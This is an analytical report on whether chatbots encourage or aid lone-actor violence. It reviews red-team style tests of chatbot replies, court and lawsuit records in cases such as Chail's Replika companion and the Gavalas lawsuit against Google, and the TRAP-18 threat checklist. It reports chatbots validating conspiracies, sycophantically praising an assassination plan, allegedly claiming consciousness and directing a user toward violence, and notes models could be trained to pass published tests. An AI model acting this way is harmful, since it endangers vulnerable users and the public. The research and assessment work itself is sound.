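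Like Claude, ChatGPT gave no high-risk replies. Zero out of 180 is reassuring but doesn't rule out an occasional failure. A chatbot that gave high-risk replies 1.7 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of giving none in 180 independent replies. The real uncertainty is greater because the ten replies in a conversation are not independent.

### Whether chatbots encouraged violence

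Dukić and colleagues report that none of the ten systems suggested or encouraged violence, and that the systems almost always argued against it. Even Arya strongly opposed violence and recommended legal political action. This is the study's most reassuring result, because urging action is the form of encouragement most closely tied to what the Islamic State's recruits went on to do.

However, this finding depends on a narrow definition of encouraging violence. The study's own list of harms includes 29 replies, 26 of them from Arya, that encouraged users to prepare for warfare or form vigilante groups. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that when a user feared crime by migrants, Arya told him to arm his household and suggested a patrol of trusted white men. A frightened user could easily take this advice as approval to use violence, even if the chatbot presented it as self-defence.

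Mainstream systems came closest to encouraging violence when they failed to object to it. In nine replies, five of them from Nomi, they were vague about violence or treated it as something that might simply happen. All nine came in the phase in which users wanted to act. They made up less than 2 percent of the replies in that phase, but failing to object may matter most there.

Validation of conspiracy theories was the most common harm, appearing in 56 percent of all high-risk replies, counting Arya's. In the terms used for human encouragers, chatbots mostly confirmed grievances, but they sometimes also directed users towards people who might do more. Several mainstream replies to misogynistic users recommended online communities of men who avoid women, or influencers such as Andrew Tate. A private conversation with a chatbot could therefore have led an isolated user into extremist company.

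The study puts the number of mainstream replies that actively encouraged or escalated extremist views at 48 in one passage, but its tables add up to 25. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the ten systems together gave 163 such replies and Arya's percentages by ideology imply that it gave 138, leaving 25 for the others. The discrepancy doesn't affect the count of high-risk replies, which the analysts scored separately. A more general weakness is that Dukić and colleagues do not report how often the two analysts agreed before discussing their scores. In fewer than 100 cases the analysts still disagreed after discussion, and the study averaged their scores where these differed by only one point and lay between 1 and 3.

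### Users who hint at an attack

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN on a test called *Killer Apps*, in which the user's violent intentions were much plainer. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten popular chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Gizmodo describes a four-message script in which two messages hinted at violence and two asked for help with it. The researchers tried each combination of chatbot and scenario twice and collected 720 replies. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the scenarios resembled real attacks, including school shootings, so not all of them were political.

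The test mostly concerned practical help, but the researchers also recorded whether a chatbot tried to dissuade the user. According to Engadget, chatbots discouraged violence in 12 percent of cases on average, while Claude did so in 76 percent. If the average includes Claude, the rate for the other nine was only about 5 percent. Active encouragement was less common. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. That would be about one in ten of its replies if all ten chatbots gave the same number of replies.

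These figures look much worse than those of Dukić and colleagues, who found that mainstream systems challenged the user more than half the time. But the two tests measured different things, because a user who states a hateful opinion invites an argument, while one who asks for information invites an answer or a refusal. Refusing alone evidently didn't count as discouragement, since Snapchat's My AI refused most requests but only Claude reliably discouraged the user. A low rate of discouragement therefore doesn't mean that the chatbots approved of violence, though it does mean that a boy who had hinted at an attack usually heard no objection to it.

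Character.AI's seven cases are also a reason not to rely too heavily on the finding that no chatbot encouraged violence. Both tests included Character.AI among the mainstream systems, but it encouraged violence in only one of them. The service has a huge number of invented characters, and their responses may vary widely. In response to *Killer Apps*, the company said that its platform carries disclaimers stating that all conversations are fictional. A disclaimer may do little for a user who already treats the character as a friend.

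### How quickly the results go out of date

Developers replace their models every few months, and most of the models in these tests now have newer versions. Google and OpenAI answered *Killer Apps* by pointing to newer models with better safety features, according to IBTimes UK. They may be right about their own products, but newer models are not always safer. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier test in which they asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. The latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, and Google's results were worse than in the earlier test.

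Gemini 3 also gave 14 of the 21 high-risk replies from general-purpose chatbots in the study by Dukić and colleagues, and Claude did best in both that study and *Killer Apps*. The two studies used very different methods, so the differences between products are probably real, at least for early 2026. But they may depend on the subject. In Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories, a Claude model nearly always promoted the theory when told to.

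A ranking of chatbots applies only to the versions tested. General patterns, such as the tendency to accept a premise without comment, may last longer because they appeared in products from several companies. The best use of a benchmark is to run the same scenarios on each new version before its release. But developers could train a model to pass a published test without making it safer in other conversations, so testers would need to keep some scenarios secret and write new ones.

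### Conversations with real users

In studies that use scripted users, the users have no months-long history with the chatbot, and nobody's beliefs are at stake. Real conversations avoid both problems, but researchers can rarely obtain them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

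These people were far from typical users. Some answered a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports such people, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. Moore and colleagues then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Because something had already gone wrong in every case in the sample, a third is not an estimate of how often chatbots respond this way to violent thoughts in general. Someone whom a chatbot had talked out of violence would have had little reason to join a support group or send in the log.

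The one-third figure is also a share of the cases in which users voiced violent thoughts, not of users or conversations. One or two people could account for many of those cases. With only 19 people in the sample, adding or removing one could change the figure considerably.

The labels are also a problem. The researchers could not closely read and label every message, so they had a language model do it, using 28 categories. They checked 560 of its decisions by hand. The kappa between the model and the researchers was 0.57 overall, close to the 0.61 among the researchers. But in the 20 messages they checked for encouragement of violence, only about three in ten of those the model flagged belonged in the category (a precision of 0.30). If the share of a third came straight from the model's labels, it could be far too high. It is more trustworthy if the researchers confirmed each flagged message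 themselves, as they did for users' suicidal thoughts.

In the logs, a chatbot became part of one user's violent belief system. The user came to think that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. The user also declared love for the chatbot, felt watched, and died by suicide while messaging it. These beliefs resembled violent political ones in combining a grievance, a target and a moral justification, but they grew out of delusions about the chatbot itself. Most of the other cases had little to do with extremism. One user, for instance, discussed supposed discoveries in physics and then tried to found a church.

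These logs may differ from the scripted tests partly because they are longer, often running to thousands of messages. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. A ten-message test ends before any such relationship can form. But it is unclear which causes which, since a chatbot's affection may keep people talking, and people who want affection may talk for longer and ask for it.

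A test closer to these cases would give a simulated user a long history with the chatbot, switch on the memory that real services use, and raise a grievance only after hundreds of messages. It would still measure only what the chatbot says. To learn what usually happens when real users voice violent thoughts, researchers would need a random sample of such conversations, including those that ended well, and only the companies have the data to draw one.

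## How to judge a chatbot's part in an attack

So many people now use chatbots that police would find long chatbot conversations on many attackers' phones even if chatbots influenced nobody. Such conversations therefore don't by themselves show that a chatbot helped drive an attacker to violence. To judge a chatbot's part in an attack, an assessor needs to know when the conversations took place, what the chatbot said, and how far to trust the people who describe them.

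### How many attackers would have used a chatbot anyway

Suppose 64 percent of an age group uses chatbots, which is plausible for teenagers in a rich country. If chatbots have no effect on violence, and attackers use them as often as their peers do, about 64 of every 100 attackers in that group will have a chat history. Journalists could truthfully report 64 attacks by chatbot users even though chatbots contributed to none of them. If only 20 percent of the group had used chatbots a few years earlier, that number would have more than tripled.

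Such a count could easily miss a real effect. If a share *u* of the group uses chatbots, and users are *r* times as likely as non-users to carry out an attack, the share of attackers who use chatbots is *ru* / (*ru* + 1 − *u*). With *u* at 0.64, a doubled risk would raise the expected number of chatbot users among 100 attackers from 64 to 78. The EU had 12 completed lone attacks in 2025, and among 12 attackers the expected number would rise only from about 8 to about 9. Even with no added risk, the number would usually fall anywhere from 5 to 11 by chance. A clear excess might only mean that isolated people are especially likely to use chatbots.

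Questions about weapons and targets call for the same caution. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, expects chatbots to appear more often in terrorism investigations, partly because many people now use them in place of search engines. He warns that the increase may reflect attackers' everyday use of the technology, which is growing across society.

Base rates can explain why an attacker had used a chatbot, but not why a reply approved of a murder. The content of a conversation is therefore much better evidence than the fact that it took place. It would still help to know how many other users received similar approval and never hurt anyone.

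### A procedure for reading a case

An assessor can work through a case in five steps.

1. Date the grievance, the intent to attack and the preparations separately. Purchases, searches and travel bookings are better evidence than what the attacker said afterwards.
2. Date the chatbot use, including when the person opened the account and when he first mentioned violence.
3. Sort the chatbot's replies by the six functions of a human encourager, such as justifying violence or urging action. Note any replies that opposed the violence, and who raised each idea first.
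4. Ask what would probably have happened without the chatbot.
5. Grade the source of each claim. A court finding is usually the most reliable, followed by a statement from police or prosecutors, an allegation in a lawsuit, and a press report that relies on one of these.

Dates can rule out some explanations. If a man who blames a ministry for ruining him bought a knife in March and opened his chatbot account in April, the chatbot can't have led him to buy it. It might still have led him to go ahead in May, especially if he had put the attack off twice and then set out the morning after the chatbot called him brave. If he had started using the chatbot before he had any thought of violence, that would prove little by itself, since something else may have turned him toward violence in between.

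A chatbot's reply might affect the decision to attack, the choice of time or target, or a decision to stop, so asking what would have happened without the chatbot means asking about each of these. If the chatbot gave practical help, the main question is whether the person could easily have found the information elsewhere. If it gave encouragement, an assessor can check whether the plan changed after a particular reply and whether anyone else was encouraging the attacker. Few cases offer evidence as clear as that of Emanuel Lutchman, who changed his plan after he spoke to his Islamic State coach.

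Each claim is graded separately, because one document can contain several kinds of claim. A judge's remarks may include agreed facts, experts' opinions and the offender's own story, and a judge only decides what the case requires. Sources also look for different things. Police and prosecutors want evidence of a crime, so they are more likely to report a question about explosives than weeks of sympathetic conversation. A family suing a chatbot company has to show that the chatbot did harm, so the family's lawyers will quote the worst replies. Ten articles about the same lawsuit count as one source.

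AI incident databases need the same care. In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) write that the database records allegations of harm and does not independently settle every factual claim. An entry is a good place to start looking for evidence.

### When Jaswant Singh Chail formed his plan

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. None of these is a terrorism offence, but his motive was at least partly political. He wanted revenge for racial discrimination in general and for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which troops under British command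 killed hundreds of unarmed Indians. He also identified with the Sith, the villains of the Star Wars films.

The best account of the case is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023). The judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days before he sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and ordered that he stay in a secure hospital until he had received the treatment he needed. His remarks let readers put the main events in order.

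| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chail visits Amritsar and becomes angry about the massacre |
| Early 2021 | He forms a plan to kill the Queen |
| February to April 2021 | He applies to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, in some cases to get near the royal family |
| September 2021 | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas", after the royal estate in Norfolk |
| 9 November 2021 | He buys the crossbow |
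| 2 December 2021 | He joins Replika and creates a companion called Sarai |
| 5 December 2021 | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
| 17 December 2021 | He tells Sarai that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 21 December 2021 | He records a video announcing the attack |
| 22 December 2021 | He asks Sarai about attacking earlier, and books a train to Windsor |
| 25 December 2021 | He enters the castle grounds and surrenders |

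Chail gave different dates for the start of his plan. He claimed in a journal to have been planning since about the end of primary school. But he also wrote in it that he would remove the parts where he was lying, and he may have rewritten some entries to fit a story. He told one psychiatrist that he had planned the attack for two or three months, and another that he had conceived it in early 2021.

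Hilliard accepted that Chail had conceived the killing earlier that year. He was sure that Chail had told the truth about why he made the job applications, whose dates nobody could alter later. The choice between these accounts hardly matters for judging the chatbot's part. Even if Chail planned the attack for only two months, he began before he had a Replika account. He bought the crossbow 23 days before he created Sarai and reached the castle grounds 23 days after he created her.

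### What the chatbot told Chail

Chail and Sarai exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. They averaged more than 200 a day between the opening of the account and the attack. The quoted replies include several kinds of encouragement and some opposition.

| Function | Reported replies from Sarai |
|---|---|
| Confirming the grievance | None reported |
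| Justifying violence | Called it "very wise" when Chail said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen |
| Giving him a heroic identity | Was impressed that he was an assassin and told him he was "very well trained" |
| Urging action or setting a time | Reassured him when he asked about going after his target earlier than planned |
| Giving practical help | According to his journal, said that the target would be at a castle |
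| Cutting him off from dissenters | None reported |
| Opposing the plan | Told him that his purpose was to live, and that it would never let him die |

The chatbot, Sarai, clearly supported violence. Chail described himself as a murderous assassin and asked whether it still loved him, and it said yes. When he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, it said it didn't think so, which removed a doubt that might have helped him. On Christmas Eve it agreed that they would be united in death. An Islamic State recruiter, Miski, made a similar promise to Elton Simpson about the virgins of paradise, but Chail would be joining the chatbot itself.

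But the idea of the attack came from Chail. He told Sarai about the planned assassination and asked about bringing it forward, and it approved. Emanuel Lutchman's coach, by contrast, chose the date for him. The romance between Chail and Sarai was a little more mutual than the planning. Sarai asked him on 9 December how he felt about role play and suggested a romantic scenario, although he had asked four days earlier whether it still loved him. A sycophantic companion would be expected to behave this way, and sycophancy may also explain why Sarai endorsed the assassination one week after telling him that his purpose was to live.

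The quoted replies come from a small part of the conversation. Prosecutors highlighted these exchanges and shared them with journalists, and Hilliard reproduced only some extracts. The quoted replies show that Sarai approved of the plan, but not whether approval was typical of the 5,000 messages or how many other times it tried to keep Chail alive.

Chail also confided in Sarai instead of people who might have warned somebody. He wrote in his journal that he had lied to pretty much everyone except Sarai, and he told his family that he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. No one else seems to have heard the plan beforehand. He tried to email his journal to his sister the night before the attack, but she didn't receive it. The video reached her and about thirty other people at 8:06 on Christmas morning, roughly four minutes before he surrendered. In a case like this, the chatbot's failure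 to alert anyone may matter as much as its encouragement, because a human friend would have had almost three weeks to call the police.

### Chail's psychosis and the chatbot's likely effect

Three psychiatrists assessed Chail and disagreed about his mental state. Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, who had treated him in hospital, thought he was psychotic at the time of the attack. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, considered him a lonely and naive young man who controlled his fantasies and knew he was talking to an AI.

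Hilliard found that Chail had lost touch with reality by Christmas Day, and described his belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot as a delusion. He could not say exactly when the psychosis began, but thought it was no earlier than September. He also found that the idea of killing the Queen was not a product of mental illness, because Chail had it before he became psychotic. Over time, the psychosis came to involve things that already preoccupied him. Hilliard therefore held Chail significantly responsible, but reduced his sentence because of his mental disorder.

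These findings make it very unlikely that the chatbot gave Chail the idea of the attack, but they leave open whether it strengthened his resolve. Brown thought that someone so lonely, depressed and suicidal would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given. Blackwood, who disagreed about the psychosis, also thought the supportive replies might have reinforced Chail's intentions. Their agreement is some evidence that the chatbot had this effect, but both worded the point cautiously, and Hilliard made no finding about how much the encouragement contributed.

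Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motivating factor, which is the best evidence that the chatbot mattered. He expected guards to shoot him, so a reason to welcome death could have made the attack easier to face. But he was already suicidal and in any case thought things would be better after death.

Chail also had encouragement from imaginary or hallucinated figures, three men and a woman, whom he had experienced since childhood. He told Blackwood that they said he was on the right path. He believed that the woman and Sarai were the same person. Without Replika he would probably still have heard the figures' approval. The app may have made the woman more vivid and available at any hour, but there is no way to know how much difference that made.

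There is little sign that Sarai changed the details of Chail's plan. Its reassurance about going earlier probably didn't set the date, because he had been looking into the royal family's Christmas since September. Its remark about a castle might have influenced where he went, but the journal entry that mentions it is too confused to show whether it did.

Sarai had praised the assassination plan, but the chatbot may have had a clearer effect in helping to stop the attack. Chail told police two months later that he had been hiding in a perfect position when he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and that he then walked up to the officer and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted that this memory made him abandon the plan. Some doubt remains, because an arrested man has good reason to say that he changed his mind, and the officer had also seen Chail and begun to approach him.

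It is reasonable to say that a chatbot encouraged Chail, but calling that radicalization is misleading because he already had the grievance, the target and the weapon when he joined Replika. Many people who get that far never attack, so the chatbot's three weeks of approval could have mattered. But given his record of preparation, he might well have gone to Windsor without it.

### Palm Springs and Pirkkala

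On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. He objected to people being born without their consent, which is an unusual ideology, and officials treated the attack as terrorism.

The reported chatbot use was purely practical. According to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research explosives about four months before the attack. Nothing in the account suggests that the chatbot approved of his beliefs or urged him to act. It may not have been his main source of technical help either. Prosecutors accused another man, Daniel Park, of supplying chemicals and staying with Bartkus for two weeks while they experimented together. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) report in *Seattle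 man charged with supplying explosive chemicals* that the authorities also said they had found handwritten notes about explosives in Park's home.

Park is also more likely than the chatbot to have encouraged Bartkus. The two men had met in online forums for people who oppose having children, and relatives said they had been visiting each other for at least a year. This doesn't prove that Park urged Bartkus to attack the clinic. The claims come from a criminal complaint, which the Department of Justice describes as merely an allegation. They also leave out when Bartkus decided on the attack, and prosecutors building a case about explosives had little reason to mention any conversations about his despair or his beliefs. We can conclude only that no one has reported anything beyond practical help.

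A police finding is much stronger evidence that an attacker used a chatbot than a claim attributed to the attacker, which could be a boast. In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three younger girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. On the day of the attack, a manifesto attributed to him included the claim that he had used ChatGPT for planning, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489*. Police later found that he had made hundreds of AI searches, including some about how to carry out the stabbing, according to MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*. That finding doesn't show what the chatbot replied.

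Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, says the boy used ChatGPT during six months of preparation and classes it as a planning aid. If so, he was already preparing when this use began. Wells adds that he used AI to draft his manifesto, which is harder to classify. Correcting his spelling would be practical help, but supplying reasons for the attack would help him justify violence. His drafts and the chatbot's replies would show which kind of help he received.

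It is also unclear whether the attack was political. The court convicted the boy of three attempted murders, but a psychiatric evaluation had found that he was not criminally responsible, and he went into involuntary treatment. Wells discusses three violent incidents, including Pirkkala, and there are at least two that he doubts were terrorism. On this evidence, Pirkkala is a case of a chatbot giving practical help to an attacker whose motive is uncertain, and it doesn't show that a chatbot radicalized anyone.

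### Jonathan Gavalas and Florida State University

The allegations about Jonathan Gavalas are far more serious. Gavalas, a 36-year-old who worked at his father's business in Florida, had died by suicide by October 2025. His family has sued Google, and an opinion article in The New Republic describes their claims.

According to the lawsuit, Gavalas began using Google's Gemini in August for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. After he switched to its voice mode, the chatbot allegedly told him it was conscious and in love with him. It allegedly convinced him that federal agents were watching him to suppress evidence of AI consciousness. On 29 September it allegedly sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck carrying a humanoid robot, together with any witnesses. He went, but no truck appeared. The family says the chatbot then encouraged him to kill himself. Google replied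 that the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play, and that its models are unfortunately not perfect.

If the family is right, Gavalas, unlike Chail, started using the chatbot before he had a grievance, a target or a date. The chatbot supplied all three, gave him a heroic role and urged him to act. His case would then be much better evidence than Chail's that a chatbot can start a person toward violence, because it is hard to imagine him looking for that truck without those conversations.

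So far, however, these are one side's claims in a lawsuit. An assessor could check many of them against the complete chat log, looking at who first mentioned the agents, the truck and the violence, whether Gavalas had asked for a story, and whether he later showed that he believed it. His medical history would matter too, because an emerging psychosis could have led to both his heavy use of the chatbot and his beliefs. In that case, the chatbot might have shaped the delusion without causing it.

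The alleged motive was not political in the usual sense, although federal agents appear in the story. It is more like the case in the chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, in which a user's violent beliefs grew out of delusions about the chatbot. A case like this can show that a chatbot moved someone toward violence, but not that it can radicalize someone for a political cause.

The New Republic argues that the Gavalas and Chail cases follow the same pattern, in which a chatbot rewards delusions and offers little resistance. The comparison is partly right, but it obscures a difference in timing. Chail had spent most of a year on his plan before he met Sarai. His case supports the claim that chatbots can encourage violence, but not the article's larger claim that they can initiate it. The larger claim depends almost entirely on what the Gavalas family can prove.

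An assessor should hold off on judging a chatbot's part in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. The New Republic mentions five cases in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks. One was in Florida and may be this shooting, but the article gives no dates, chatbot replies or motive for it. That is enough reason to ask for the chat log, but not enough to establish a political motive or to decide whether the chatbot gave practical help, encouraged the attack or was used only coincidentally.

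### What the case collections count

Organisations have begun to collect such cases, and their totals are easy to misread. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave some support. ICCT had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It looked for cases where AI was used to prepare violence and deliberately left out the many extremists who use AI only for propaganda.

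Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives larger numbers. The London-based non-profit's tracker has more than 30 public cases involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. It lists only cases where AI served as what the organisation calls an "operational assistant", but it covers any mass violence as well as terrorism and extremism, so it can include killings with no political motive. Unlike ICCT's count, it has no geographical limit. Adding the two totals would probably count some cases twice, since both use public cases.

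Both collections select cases for practical involvement, so neither total counts cases of encouragement. Both would exclude a man whose chatbot told him for months that he was right to hate his neighbours but never helped with a plan. The cases also do not all involve isolated people, as one involved a cell whose members had one another for encouragement. In *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, McElroy (2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that this cell, which was aligned with al-Qaeda, used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025.

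The 70 deaths occurred in attacks where AI had some operational role, but most or all of those people might have died without it. Wells concluded that none of the public cases he knew of in September 2025 appeared to show AI providing a capability that would have been hard to get another way. More cases have come to light since then, and each would have to be judged separately on what the attacker could have done without the chatbot.

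Public descriptions are detailed enough for a rough count of ten cases. In seven of them, the reported or alleged role of AI was limited to practical help:

- Palm Springs
- Pirkkala
- New Delhi
- a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025
- an attempted knife attack on police in Tira, Israel
- a device thrown onto subway tracks in New York in June 2025
- a suspected school attack plot for which Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026

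Chail's is the only one of the ten cases in which messages presented in court show a chatbot approving of an attack. In two others, the Gavalas case and the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, encouragement or something close to it is an allegation. Lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that ChatGPT became the attacker's trusted confidant.

Encouragement is established in one of the ten cases and alleged in two more. The established case is Chail's attack, which happened in 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. The ten cases are only those that researchers and journalists have described, so they can't show how often chatbots encourage attackers. Researchers and journalists learned of most of them through investigators who were looking for evidence of planning. Encouragement may be missing from some files because nobody read the rest of the conversation,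 or nobody published it.

Varga argues that chatbots can be an environment in which people radicalize as well as a tool for planning, and that counter-terrorism agencies failed to detect the AI use in nearly all of the five recent cases he examines. He accepts that the AI use in several of these cases was mainly practical and that the evidence does not prove a single causal pathway. He also has a commercial interest in the problem, because he founded a company that has developed a system for monitoring conversations with AI. His point about detection is sound, but it doesn't show that the undetected conversations contributed to the attacks, since agencies can just as easily miss conversations that made no difference.

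A more useful collection would start with all known attackers in a given period, including those who never used a chatbot. For each attacker, researchers would record when the intent formed, when any chats began and what the chatbot replied, and note cases where nobody had access to the chat log. They could then compare chatbot use among attackers with use among people of the same age, and count encouragement separately from help with planning. Investigators already hold much of this information, but they tend to release only the parts a prosecution needs.

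## Finding the few dangerous users among many conversations

A company that hopes to prevent an attack has to find the attacker beforehand, among hundreds of millions of users who will never hurt anyone, whereas investigators read his chats already knowing what he did. Software has to do most of the searching for statements of intent and other warning signs, because no staff could read so many conversations.

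### How often lone attackers reveal their plans

Most lone attackers disclose something beforehand, but estimates of how many depend on what researchers count as disclosure. *Leaking in terrorist attacks*, a review of the international literature, reports that up to 90 percent of terrorist offenders leaked in some form. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) distinguished several kinds of disclosure in 55 cases from Europe and North America.

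| What the attackers revealed to others | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Extremist convictions | 86% |
| Signs of suspicious and possibly violent activity | 58% |
| A wish to commit some unspecified attack | about 33% |
| A specific intention, such as killing a particular person | 26% |

Only the last two rows show leakage in the strict sense of telling a third party about an intended attack, and even in those rows the result depends on how researchers word the question. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) cites a finding by Gill and colleagues that family and friends knew of a specific intent to engage in terrorism in 64 percent of 119 cases. Yet 43 of the 55 cases in the table came from those 119.

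The table may also exaggerate how much attackers reveal, because Schuurman and colleagues chose cases with plenty of information about the preparations, and attackers who tell nobody leave less for researchers to find. They warn that attackers who keep quiet are among the most dangerous, and cite Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011.

Rose and Morrison studied 31 people convicted in the United States over plots inspired by the Islamic State. Twelve had acted entirely alone, and the rest in twos or threes. Twenty-six had leaked. Of these, 21 told people they believed were fellow sympathizers, 17 leaked publicly, for instance on Twitter, and ten told family or friends. Only one told someone he knew to be a law enforcement officer.

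Many of the supposed sympathizers worked for the FBI. Its undercover agents or informants had been in contact with 22 of the 26 people who leaked and with none of the five who didn't. Some suspects may have revealed their plans only because an agent asked. Two of the 26 who leaked went on to start an attack, compared with three of the five who didn't leak. Leaking probably helped the authorities stop people, but these numbers are small, and the people who leaked may have been less determined.

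Disclosures that would be more useful to the police were less likely to appear online. In Rose and Morrison's cases, 78 percent of those who leaked support for the cause did so online, compared with 44 percent of those who leaked intent and 35 percent of those who leaked details of the plan. People who leaked intent or details online mostly did so in messaging apps. A conversation with a chatbot is more like a private message than a public post, so people might tell a chatbot what they would not put on Facebook. Jaswant Singh Chail did, but nobody has measured how many attackers do.

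Judging these remarks also requires knowing how often harmless people make them. In the survey by Clemmow and colleagues, 12.8 percent of the people who answered directly had expressed a desire to hurt others. If a third of attackers reveal a wish to attack, such a remark is only about two and a half times as common among attackers as among the public. The comparison is rough because the questions were not identical, but it suggests that a violent remark alone is weak evidence.

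### The TRAP-18 checklist

Threat assessors therefore look for several signs together. One of their main tools for lone attackers is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy developed. It has eight warning behaviours, which tend to appear close to an attack, and ten characteristics that are usually present much earlier. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) defines all 18. The last column of the table applies the warning behaviours to a chat.

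| Warning behaviour | Meaning | What a chat might show |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Questions about a target, but rarely purchases or visits |
| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life deteriorate | The same subject every night, but the deterioration only if the user describes it |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or an agent of the cause, or identifying with earlier attackers | Statements such as "I'm a soldier now" |
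| Novel aggression | A first act of violence unrelated to the plan, often to test oneself | Nothing, unless the user mentions it |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | A sudden rise in messages about the target, but no errands or journeys |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of the intent to attack | A statement of intent to the chatbot |
| Last resort | Feeling that violence is necessary and time is short | Deadlines, farewells or talk of having no choice |
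| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | A draft of the threat, if the user asks for help with it |

Three of the ten longer-term characteristics would also show up clearly in a chat: a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, and a change in thinking and emotion, in which the person starts preaching instead of arguing and their anger turns into contempt. Five others concern the person's life: rejection by a group, a serious career setback, the lack of any lasting intimate relationship, mental disorder and past criminal violence. A lonely user may tell a chatbot about these, but the company can't easily check them.

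The remaining two are inventive tactics and dependence on a virtual community, which means actively discussing extreme beliefs with other people online. A man who discusses such beliefs only with a chatbot would not meet this definition, even if the chatbot had taken the community's place.

Chail's messages to his Replika companion would have matched at least two of the warning behaviours. Calling himself an assassin suggests identification, and announcing his plan was leakage. A reviewer would still have needed to know whether he was playing a game. He had already bought a crossbow, which was better evidence, and a shop's records would show that purchase more reliably than his chats.

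People close to an attacker can notice things that a chatbot company cannot. A European study by the British security think tank RUSI (2016) found that 34 percent of the lone attackers it examined had shown a change in behaviour. A sister may notice that her brother has stopped eating with the family, but the company sees only that he writes more at dinner time.

Guldimann and Meloy propose that a single warning behaviour justifies active management of a case, such as interviewing the person and checking records, while longer-term characteristics by themselves call only for monitoring. They make an exception for the combination of grievance, ideology and changed thinking, which may justify active management even without a warning behaviour. The rule makes sense for people already known to the police, but a chatbot company that applied it to all its users would find those three characteristics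 in an enormous number of angry people with strong political opinions.

### How accurate TRAP-18 is

The published results for TRAP-18 look impressive. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* pooled four studies, covering 238 people, that compared radicalized people who had been violent with others who had not. The number of indicators a person showed had a correlation of 0.62 with violence, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for well-established tools that predict other kinds of violence or reoffending.

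The review urges caution because this figure is unusually high. The four results ranged from 0.21 to 0.82, and the highest came from a study of 44 people, only two of whom had been violent. All four studies used cases whose outcomes were already known, so hindsight may have influenced the scores. No study has assessed people with TRAP-18 and then tracked what they did, and the review found no direct evidence of how many harmless people the tool would mark as dangerous.

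The four studies also tested a count of the checklist's indicators, but its publisher, MHS, says on its *TRAP-18* page that assessors should not use a count to determine a level of risk, because the tool is meant to organise information for a professional's judgment. It is still unknown whether professionals who use the checklist judge people more accurately than those who don't.

Missing information is another problem. In one study described in the review, researchers using public sources lacked information on an average of 10.4 of the tool's 18 items for European lone attackers and 7.3 for American ones. The tool recommended active monitoring for fewer of the Europeans, although everyone in the sample had taken part in an attack or belonged to a terrorist group. A company reviewer with only a chat log would have similar gaps, and might mistake missing information for evidence of low risk.

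Several studies have found that the same behaviours distinguish attackers from other people of concern. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, which Meloy co-wrote, lists these as pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort. Most attackers also leak, but leakage is not on the list, perhaps because many harmless people come to the attention of the police by leaking too.

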